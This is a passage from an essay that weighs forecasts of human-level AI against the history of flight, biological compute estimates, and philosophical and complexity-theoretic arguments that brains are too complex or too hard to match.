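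The data are rough. Many of the steam engine points use the weight of a whole locomotive, the figure for muscle comes from one species of bird, and the assistant could not find the power or weight of many early engines. Kokotajlo thinks better data would not change the picture much.

Physics explains why the ratio matters. An aircraft of weight *W* flying level at speed *v* needs at least the power

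*P* = *W* × *v* / (*L*/*D*),

where *L*/*D* is the ratio of lift to drag. Take a machine of 340 kilograms, about the weight of the Wrights' aeroplane with its pilot, moving through the air at 13 metres a second. If *L*/*D* is 3, it needs about 14 kilowatts. If better wings raise *L*/*D* to 6, it needs about 7. Good wings can therefore make up for a weak engine, and a strong engine for poor wings.

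But a powerful engine alone was not enough. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine of about 52 horsepower, while the Wrights had one of about 12 that weighed nearly as much. Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo answers that insight determined who would invent the aeroplane, but the decade depended on engines. The next few years fit this fairly well, since Alberto Santos-Dumont flew near Paris in 1906 with a 50-horsepower engine and much cruder controls than the Wrights had.

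### Compute in the part of engine power

Kokotajlo compares compute in AI to the engine in flight. Compute determines how large a network developers can train and for how long. He argues that more of it makes a working design easier to find, because wasteful designs become good enough. He does not claim that making a failed design bigger will make it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would have failed even with an engine a hundred times more powerful.

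To illustrate this, he described a crude U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor on each tip, which anyone with a powerful enough engine could supposedly have flown. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity does not steady such a craft. The example therefore slightly weakens his argument, because the extra power would have lifted the craft, but somebody would still have had to work out how to balance it.

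The counterpart of bird muscle is the amount of computing that a human brain does while it grows up. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the brain's computing power. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, and finds figures from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. He adds that the right software may be very hard to create. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, supposes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. ("TAI" is transformative AI, which in her account could raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30.) The human lifetime estimate is then

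10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

With Carlsmith's range for the brain, it lies anywhere between 10^22 and 10^26.

Developers passed the central figure years ago. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to the French AI safety centre CeSIA. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's records was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Its successor, Grok 4, had the largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, at about 5 × 10^26. That is 500 human lifetimes of computation at the central figure, and it exceeds the top of the range. Many of these figures are estimates from outside the companies, and Epoch AI marks its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

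The optimist in Kokotajlo's debate expected human-level AI within a few years of this milestone, but Cotra never did. She thought that even if a human lifetime was the right starting point, developers would need about a thousand times more compute, or 10^27 FLOP, mainly because AI systems learn from so much more data than people do. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which a person would need about a hundred lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and undisclosed runs may well have reached 10^27 FLOP by now.

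Cotra also doubted that a lifetime was the right starting point. In 2020, that starting point implied a substantial chance that transformative AI would have needed less compute than AlphaStar had used, which was about 10^23 FLOP. Several companies could have afforded much more, and none had produced transformative AI. She put more weight on estimates for training a network about as powerful as a brain with the methods of the time. These had medians from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long the network had to work before anyone could judge its performance. Repeating all the computing done by animal brains during evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP. The evolutionary figure is 10^17 times the lifetime figure, so the choice of biological comparison matters far more than the precision of any one estimate.

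Grok 4's results also suggest that compute isn't all that matters. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made, which would put xAI in a position similar to Langley's.

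### Yudkowsky's criticism of biological estimates

Yudkowsky thinks that estimates of this kind are worthless for predicting dates. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988, from studies of the retina, that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive with them. The supercomputers were ready in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

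The arrival date depends on three quantities, and Moravec could measure only one of them. Let *H*(*t*) be the hardware available in year *t*, *K*(*t*) what researchers know by then about building minds, and *R*(*K*) the hardware that people with that much knowledge would need. Human-level AI becomes possible when

*H*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)).

Moravec had a good graph of *H*, but nobody has one of *K* or *R*. Nobody can derive them from the brain either, because it shows only how much computing evolution needed with methods very unlike an engineer's. Yudkowsky is confident that people who really understood intelligence could build a mind with less computing power than a brain uses. Knowledge mostly accumulates, so *R* falls over time, and an estimate based on today's methods is more likely to be too high than too low.

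Yudkowsky also argues that the same reasoning fails when applied to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI should have appeared when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy differently from brains, and he says they use computation differently too. AI development so far supports him, since developers have used human lifetimes' worth of compute to train networks much smaller than a brain on far more text than any person could read. He adds that if matching a brain's computing power were enough, supercomputers should already have come closer to the agility and eyesight of spiders.

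Engine power is a better measure than the 20 watts, because the same equation for level flight applies to a gliding albatross and an aeroplane. No known equation relates compute to intelligence in both brains and machines. Researchers have fitted scaling laws, formulas for how a model's loss falls as compute grows, to artificial networks, but these don't show where a human brain would lie on the curve. The lack of a shared equation seems to be the weakest point in the analogy. Kokotajlo can show that the brain's complexity is poor evidence that AI is hard without showing that the brain's computing power is good evidence of when AI will arrive.

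Cotra's general approach has held up better than Yudkowsky expected, though her dates have not. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compares her assumptions with later measurements of effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that compounds to a 140,000-fold gain instead of a 600-fold one. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year, while she had assumed about 1.3-fold. Putting the measured rates into a later model of the same type moves its date for human-level AI to about 2030.

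Yudkowsky was therefore right that Cotra's date would prove too late and that growing knowledge would be a large part of the reason. But he had expected a new approach that a calculation like hers could not capture, and Alexander finds no such approach up to early 2026. The corrected date is still only a forecast. It matches what many people in the field now expect, but that is much weaker support than an actual arrival would be.

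### How engineered designs compare with natural ones

If Kokotajlo is right about evolution, machines should often be useful while they are still much less efficient than the living things they resemble. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with ten aircraft on two measures. The first is distance flown per unit of energy, and the second multiplies that by the flyer's mass, which favours heavy machines. The table gives the central estimates for five of the twelve flyers.

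| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft, beats the albatross by a factor of 50 on the first measure, but the butterfly beats the Zephyr by a factor of more than 200 on the second. The answer also depends heavily on which machines are in the sample. Until the Zephyr was added in 2022, the albatross led on the first measure, ahead of the 747 by a factor of between 1.7 and 7.7. The researchers regard the results as weak evidence about what engineers or evolution could achieve, since the sample is small and neither the animals nor the machines are built purely for these measures.

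Of the entries, the Wright Flyer best supports Kokotajlo's argument, because it flew despite being about fifty times less efficient than an albatross on the measure that favours heavy flyers.

Outside flight, machines more often do worse than their natural counterparts. Cotra cites a brief survey by Christiano, in which machines typically used 10 to 1,000 times more energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. A dialysis machine draws two or three kilowatts while it runs, whereas a whole human body needs about 80 watts. Solar panels turn slightly more of the sunlight they catch into usable energy than leaves do, but the fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, and no factory can turn sunlight into new solar panels nearly that fast. Cotra compares training an AI model to manufacturing an organ, and using the model to running the organ day to day. She multiplies the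 lifetime estimate by a thousand partly because of the large gap in manufacturing costs.

These gaps are large, but computing power has often grown by similar factors within a decade or two. A more serious problem is that such a survey can include only functions that engineers have already imitated. Nobody has built a machine that can permanently do everything a liver does, partly because biologists do not understand all of the liver's functions well enough. The products of evolution that are hardest to copy may therefore be missing from the comparison, and the brain could be one of them.

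### Where flight may be a poor guide

The builder of a flying machine can tell within seconds whether it flies, but there is no such test for intelligence. The parody *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* mocks critics who dismiss AI by listing what it can't do. It argues that aeroplanes need regular refuelling, flap their wings much too slowly and could never keep steady in winds that barely affect a hummingbird.

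The joke is a fair reply to anyone who says that machines must resemble brains to be useful. But some of the gaps it lists are real, and more than a century after the Wright brothers' first flight, no aircraft can do most of what a bird does. Human-level AI would have to do most of what a person does, so the history of flight is better evidence for machines that are enormously useful in some ways than for machines that match people at nearly everything. Kokotajlo partly allows for this, pointing out that AI could transform the world, for instance as a very powerful research tool, while remaining worse than people at some things.

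Flight may also be an unusually favorable example. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested nuclear fusion, which seems to be a counterexample. The Sun proves that fusion works, physicists know roughly what temperatures and pressures they need, and stronger magnets could help fusion as better engines helped flight. Yet after some seventy years of research, fusion still does not supply electricity to homes. Another reader noted that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but human-like intelligence evolved only once, so flight may be easier to achieve.

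Kokotajlo picked power per unit of weight before he saw the data, which partly protects him from the charge of hindsight. But he already knew that flight had succeeded, and when. He calls the case "weak evidence" and would like someone to study many attempts to build things that have an obvious counterpart in nature. If flight proved typical, he would count that as strong evidence that advanced AI is near.

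The Wrights also borrowed one important principle from birds. Wilbur noticed that buzzards recover their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers built wings that twisted in a similar way. They ignored feathers and flapping. AI researchers have likewise borrowed from the brain the idea of a network that learns by changing the strength of its connections, and left out most of the biology. They may need to borrow or invent much more. Kokotajlo calls the missing ingredients "special sauce" and considers the amount required the biggest uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive.

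## The objection that brains are too complex to match

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Kokotajlo argues that evolution would have produced something this intricate even if a simpler design worked, so the intricacy alone proves little. But several philosophers and scientists have given more specific reasons to think engineers will fail to match the brain, or will need far longer than optimists expect.

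### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The best-known early critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he reviewed AI's first decade and found that in field after field, quick success on simple tasks was followed by confident forecasts and then very little progress. In machine translation, for example, researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954. Five American government agencies spent about $20 million on the problem over the next ten years, but in 1966 a National Academy of Sciences report found no useful machine translation and no prospect of any soon.

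Two AI researchers defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. Every branch brings the climber a little nearer, but reaching the moon takes entirely different techniques.

Dreyfus thought AI was in this position because of how its programs handled context. They applied rules that programmers had written to facts that programmers had entered, but what a fact means depends on the situation. A knife means one thing at dinner, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight. To recognise which situation it is in, the program needs a rule that picks out relevant features, such as plates. Which features are relevant depends on a broader context, so the program needs another rule to recognise that context, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this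 regress because they are already in a situation they understand through their bodies, needs and upbringing. To give a computer the same flexibility, a programmer would have to write down everything people take for granted.

Dreyfus used this argument to sort intelligent activities by how well computers could handle them.

| Type of activity | Examples | Dreyfus's judgement in 1972 |
|---|---|---|
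| Associationistic | Rote learning, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, proofs by a fixed procedure | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs without a fixed procedure | Partly programmable |
| Nonformal | Riddles, real translation, recognising distorted patterns | Intractable |

Computers now do well in all four rows. They have beaten the world champions at chess and Go, and they translate fluently and recognise faces in poor photographs. Dreyfus also argued that a mechanical arm controlled by a computer could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, which Papert (1968) mocked in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Robots have since played ping-pong against people.

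But Dreyfus's main target was programs with hand-written rules, and those never mastered the tasks in the fourth row. The systems that translate well today learned from examples. Dreyfus did ask in 1972 whether a computer might start out like a child and become intelligent by learning. He replied that the question went beyond the psychology and computing of the time, though he suspected that learning required the same human abilities as mature thought.

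He was therefore right that AI needed a different technique, but the change came in several steps. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces it from the perceptron, a simple learning network of 1958, to an influential 1986 paper on training networks with several layers. Researchers used three layers in the 1990s and dozens or hundreds in the 2010s.

Neural networks were back in fashion when Dreyfus returned to the subject with his brother Stuart, an engineer, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). The brothers welcomed networks' ability to learn a skill without anyone having a theory of it, but thought that networks might only be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They worried about how networks would generalise. A network has to treat some new cases as the same type as its training examples, and any set of examples fits more than one type.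 The sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, by doubling, or with 14, by adding 2, then 4, then 6. Most people share a sense of which answer is reasonable. To share it too, the brothers suggested, a network might need the size and structure of a human brain, and perhaps also human desires and a body that can get hurt.

Language models are strong evidence against most of this. They have no bodies and are built very differently from brains, yet they usually interpret an ambiguous request the way a person would. The brothers seem to have underestimated how much common sense a network could learn from what people write. But their point about generalisation still holds. A network can answer every training example correctly and have learned a different rule from the one its developers intended.

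### Mitchell's fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the tree argument to newer systems in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first fallacy it describes is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as first steps towards something much more general. Mitchell agrees with Dreyfus that the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

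*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk by Mitchell on these fallacies. One comes from describing programs in human terms. People who say a program is "reading" when it extracts information from a text may start to credit it with everything a human reader can do. Mitchell also warned against dismissing features of human thought as quirks of one species, since any general intelligence might need some of them.

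The methods behind two of Mitchell's examples, Deep Blue and Watson, led to little outside their own fields. Successors to the third, GPT-3, use the same basic approach with far more compute and, later, reinforcement learning, and they now write software and prove new theorems. So, as Mitchell argued, an impressive result is poor evidence that its method will go much further, but some methods do. One early sign that GPT-3's might was that it could do many tasks nobody had specifically trained it to do.

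### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published an essay against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to far surpass human intelligence by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument step by step. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that researchers could get the software only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

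They argued that duplicating a brain would fail because a good scan doesn't show what the parts do. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison to simulating a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy. The diagram wouldn't be enough, because the programmer would also have to know how everything works together.

Detailed understanding would come too slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Evolution and experience have refined each circuit in the brain individually, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, reprints this part of the essay and suggests that the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that a theory sometimes makes the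 world simpler, as Newton's did. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody had known about.

Even a strong brake need not stop progress. Suppose each advance takes twice as much work as the one before, while the effort going into the field doubles every two years. Researchers then make one advance every two years, or 17 between 2011 and 2045. Nobody knows whether 17 would be enough. AI Impacts similarly criticizes Allen and Greaves for saying that progress is slow and that there is far to go without measuring either, so a reader can't tell whether the goal could be reached by any particular date.

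### What the size of the genome shows

Kurzweil's main argument against claims of this kind is that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record. That gives

3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 million bytes,

or 750 megabytes. Kurzweil rounded this up to 800. Since much of the genome is repetitive, he estimated that compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain and concluded that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate one.

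The genome is much too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing where each of 100 trillion connections goes would take roughly 450 terabytes, or 600,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome. Kurzweil recognises this in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he estimates that the brain's connections contain a million times as much information as the genome. He explains that the genome specifies processes that start out partly random and then organise themselves.

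The biologist PZ Myers thought the calculation was worthless. His *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* argues that the genome is only data and the real program is the growth of the organism, in which billions of cells respond to each other and their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein active in the brain. It has only 184 amino acids, which would come to about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's simulation. But to understand what it does, biologists had to do experiments to find out how it interacts with several other proteins.

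Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reconstruct a brain from its genome. He was answering people who thought that a system comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain is highly repetitive. In the cerebellum, for example, one module of four neuron types occurs about ten billion times. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that neurons of the same type still differ in important ways that the genome doesn't specify. He also argued that nobody can measure the information in a seed and treat it as a limit on the complexity of what grows from it. Counting the transistors in an Intel processor, for example, doesn't show how much information it takes to write Microsoft Word.

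The 750 megabytes limit how much of the brain's design a child can inherit through DNA. They don't limit the complexity of an adult brain, which also contains a lifetime of learning. An equivalent computer program could also be longer than 750 megabytes, because a programmer would have to supply a substitute for the cell chemistry that carries out the genome's instructions. Even a short program can be very hard to find, since there are 2^200,000,000 possible programs of 25 million bytes.

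Language models are also much larger than the instructions used to produce them. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections. At two bytes each they take up 350 gigabytes, but the code for training such a network can be a few thousand lines long. That code relies on large software libraries, much as the genome relies on the cell, and the information stored in the weights comes from the training text. Kurzweil was therefore right that short instructions can produce something very complicated, but his estimate doesn't help anyone work out which instructions would produce a mind.

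### Whether a brain is a computer

The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to describing the brain in terms of programs. In an excerpt from *The Brain, In Theory*, Brette (2026) argues that something is programmable if a user can change parts of it at will to make it do what the user wants, and that nothing programs the brain in this sense. Evolution doesn't, because it selects among random changes, most of them unspecific, such as one that makes the whole brain bigger, and the genome doesn't record the strengths of the connections between neurons. The brain doesn't program itself either, because experience changes its connections through fixed biological processes. A cat, for example, can't rewire itself to play chess.

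In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that a network of simple on-off neurons can carry out any logical function if somebody chooses the right connections. Brette also criticises this result, arguing that a pile of transistors isn't a computer just because it could compute anything if somebody wired it correctly.

Real neurons are also much more complicated than the ones McCulloch and Pitts described. According to Quanta Magazine, a modern artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. Even a maggot neuron that only signals how far the body has stretched has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. Chemicals called neuromodulators change how whole circuits behave over seconds or minutes, and the neurobiologist Mac Shine says nobody would know where to put them in an artificial network.

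These are good reasons to reject the quick argument that because a brain is a computer, a computer can do whatever a brain does. They also count against Kurzweil's step from genome to lines of code. But they don't show that computers can't match what brains achieve. Computers can forecast storms, for example, even though a storm isn't a computer. Dreyfus had doubts about digital computers, but he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, using parts sufficiently like human ones.

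### What evolution shows

Brains also give optimists an argument. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who know what they want should be able to produce it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this reasoning in a 2012 paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, which Sarma and colleagues review. But anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Intelligence might evolve on one Earth-like planet in 10 or on one in 10^1,000, and in either case all observers would find that it had evolved on their own planet. Given that an observer exists, the probability of this observation is 1 under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule it does not change their relative odds.

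The intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants is evidence that avoids this problem, because people could have existed to ask the question even if these animals had all been stupid. The ancestors of octopuses separated from those of humans more than 500 million years ago, which suggests that evolution can reach a fair degree of intelligence by separate routes. But none of these animals reached human level, so they are not direct evidence about how hard the last step was.

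The timing of the last step may help us estimate how improbable it was. If a step would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable, then on the few planets where it happens, it is about equally likely to happen at any time in the available period. Suppose human-level intelligence became possible with the first primates, roughly 60 million years ago, and would have remained possible for another billion years. If the step was very improbable, then given that it happened at all, it had only about a 6 percent chance of happening this early. This is modest evidence that the step was not so improbable, though the result depends heavily on when we assume the period began.

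The answer also depends on how people should reason from their own existence. Under one view, the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. If intelligence evolves on one planet in 10, there should be 10^999 times as many planets with observers as if it evolves on one in 10^1,000. Our existence would then be overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Other views give that hypothesis no such advantage. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument".

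Even if the argument works, it shows only that a search on evolution's scale can succeed. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports Bostrom and Shulman's estimate that computers would need more than another century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to match all the computation in the evolution of intelligence. Engineers therefore need a search method that uses much less computation.

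### Training instead of design

The AI researcher Richard Sutton offered an important reply to the complexity objection in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that during 70 years of AI research, people kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but search and learning, general methods that could use more computation, eventually did much better in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton agreed with the objectors that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He concluded that developers should stop trying to write those contents down and build only the methods that let a machine find them.

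A language model begins training with random weights. A procedure called backpropagation works out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss *L*, and the training program then changes every weight *w* slightly in the direction that lowers it:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. It repeats this throughout training. Nobody decides what any particular weight is for. Evolution has to try out random changes on whole animals, but backpropagation finds a useful direction for billions of weights at once, which is one reason why training can be so much cheaper.

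This removes a premise that Allen and Greaves needed. *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments, quotes their claim that nobody can create the necessary software without first having "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". Developers have created very capable software without that understanding. The neuroscientist's essay *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, published by The Transmitter, points out that every weight in ChatGPT can be studied, but that this has not led to any immediate or deep understanding of how it works.

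Developers also didn't make this progress by copying the brain more closely. A decade ago, recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which feed their own activity back into themselves as brains do, seemed the best way to handle language. The Transformer dropped those loops. It has no internal way to track time, so without help from other software, ChatGPT can't wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada. The Transformer's central operation multiplies two sets of neural activity together, which would be awkward to do with real neurons.

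One of Myers's examples in 2010 was predicting how a protein folds from its sequence, which he described as an unsolved first step. AI systems have since learned to predict the structure of almost any known protein with high accuracy, largely from proteins whose structures biologists had already worked out. Myers's actual forecast was more cautious and came true. He said that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence.

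Sutton's lesson has limits. People still choose a network's structure, its training data and the answers it gets rewarded for. Gundlach and colleagues found that a few such choices account for much of the gain in efficiency. Language models also got much of their common sense from people, so their success is weaker evidence that a machine could develop intelligence from scratch.

### Objections that remain

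The complexity brake may still describe neuroscience well. Simulating a particular person's brain would require knowing which of its details matter, and we learn little about that from the success of language models. The Dreyfus brothers' argument about bodies may also partly hold for physical work, since there is no store of recorded movement comparable to the text on the internet.

Whether other objections hold depends on what the critic means. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that AI systems "do not understand anything", and the neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy said that they have "no way to reason" like a human brain. If these are claims about what the systems can do, they are out of date, because models now prove new theorems. If they are claims about how the systems work inside, they may be true, but they are of little use for predicting which tasks AI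 will be able to do next.

Continual learning comes closer to what Kokotajlo asks for, an ability that AI needs and can't easily acquire. A person in a new job keeps learning from it for years, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it has to rely on notes and the text it is given. Ramaswamy's group has proposed that networks could learn more continuously if they included something like the brain's neuromodulators. In an earlier experiment, the group found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. If continual learning requires many such features, and each is hard to find, the brain's complexity could still delay human-level AI considerably, but it may hardly matter if good notes and regular retraining are enough.

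## Mathematical arguments that human-level AI is out of reach

Dreyfus, Allen and Greaves argued mainly from the record of research that minds are too complex to build. Other critics have tried to prove it mathematically, which would be a much stronger argument because no amount of funding can overcome a proven limit. But a theorem applies only to the problem its author defined, and most of the dispute is about whether AI developers face that problem.

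Several of these arguments concern tractability. A problem is tractable if the work needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*^2 or *n*^3. If the work grows exponentially, as 2^*n* does, computers can solve only small cases. At *n* = 100, *n*^3 is a million steps, which a phone can do in an instant, but 2^*n* is about 10^30 steps, which would take a machine doing 10^18 steps a second about 40,000 years. A machine a thousand times faster could only reach *n* = 110 in the same time. No one knows a tractable method for any of the large family of problems called NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists believe that none exists.

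### Learning human behaviour from examples

The most ambitious recent proof comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages that no real developer has. Ingenia can collect perfect records of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, present or future. The task is to find a program *A*, small enough to fit in the available memory, that meets this condition:

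P(*A*'s response to situation *s* is human-like) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

Here *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be small, but it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, only one of them human-like, and *ε*(*n*) = 1/*n*. With *n* = 100, the program only has to be right 51 percent of the time. Ingenia also doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt. Even with these allowances, the task is intractable according to the theorem.

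The proof is a reduction, meaning it shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The solver is guaranteed that either some small, fast program always predicts *y* from *x*, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must say which. A 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that telling these two cases apart is intractable, even though they are very different.

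Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method the pairs, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the human response.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh pairs. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

This procedure is fast and almost always right, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So Ingenia's method can't exist.

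Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human until someone tests them rigorously. They argue that learning one mental ability at a time wouldn't help, because if engineers could quickly learn the parts and combine them, the whole task would be tractable after all.

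### The assumption about the data

The problem with step 1 is that the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance need not represent human behaviour. They may come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including one scrambled by a cryptographic function. Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and useless on pairs like these. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

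Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things that computers already do. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, leaves the mathematics unchanged, but neural networks have been learning to label those photographs since 2012. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

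Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and developers can choose networks that suit the structure of their data. Van Rooij and colleagues' result isn't a lower bound on the real difficulty, although they present it as one. Ingenia's perfect data make the task easier than a developer's, but Ingenia's method must also cope with any data, which makes the task harder.

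To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. This might be possible because people can carry out algorithms that scramble their input, so records of their behaviour might contain some unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy answers that people have small working memories and usually need pen and paper to run such algorithms. If the data include the written steps, the pattern may be easy to learn. No machine can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret key if the data leave out the key, but this task hardly tests intelligence.

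Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced people who talk. Anyone who thinks no physical process can feasibly do this must accept either that NP-hard problems are tractable or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. It is simpler to give up the belief that the task is intractable, though the second option is less absurd than it sounds, because observers exist only on planets where the unlikely event happened. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. The argument also doesn't bear directly on van Rooij's theorem, because evolution didn't work by studying records of human behaviour.

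### Brains as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human-level AI is impossible "for mathematical reasons", though they use no complexity theory of this kind. Landgrebe runs an AI software company and Smith is a philosopher. Their first premise is that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system. Their second is that nobody can create a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer.

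Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that human-level AI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and don't rule out that another kind of theory could work. He also argues that an AI needs to do what a brain does, which doesn't require a perfect model of one.

Their second premise is most plausible if "model" means exact prediction. Weather is a complex system too, and small errors in the starting measurements make a detailed forecast worthless after a couple of weeks. But a simulation that runs for a year still produces realistic storms, though not on the right dates. Similarly, it may never be possible to predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday, but a machine can hold an intelligent conversation without predicting that. Developers built language models without needing a model of the brain. For the conclusion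 to follow, the premise would have to rule out every machine with human-level abilities, including those that work quite differently from a brain.

### Gödel's theorem

An older argument goes further and holds that no computer could match the human mind, even with unlimited time. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right, no machine can have every human cognitive ability, even in principle.

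The argument rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* that amounts to "these axioms do not prove *G*". If the axioms did prove *G*, they would contradict themselves. Since the axioms are consistent, they don't prove *G*, so *G* is true. A person can follow this reasoning and see that *G* is true, even though the axioms cannot prove it.

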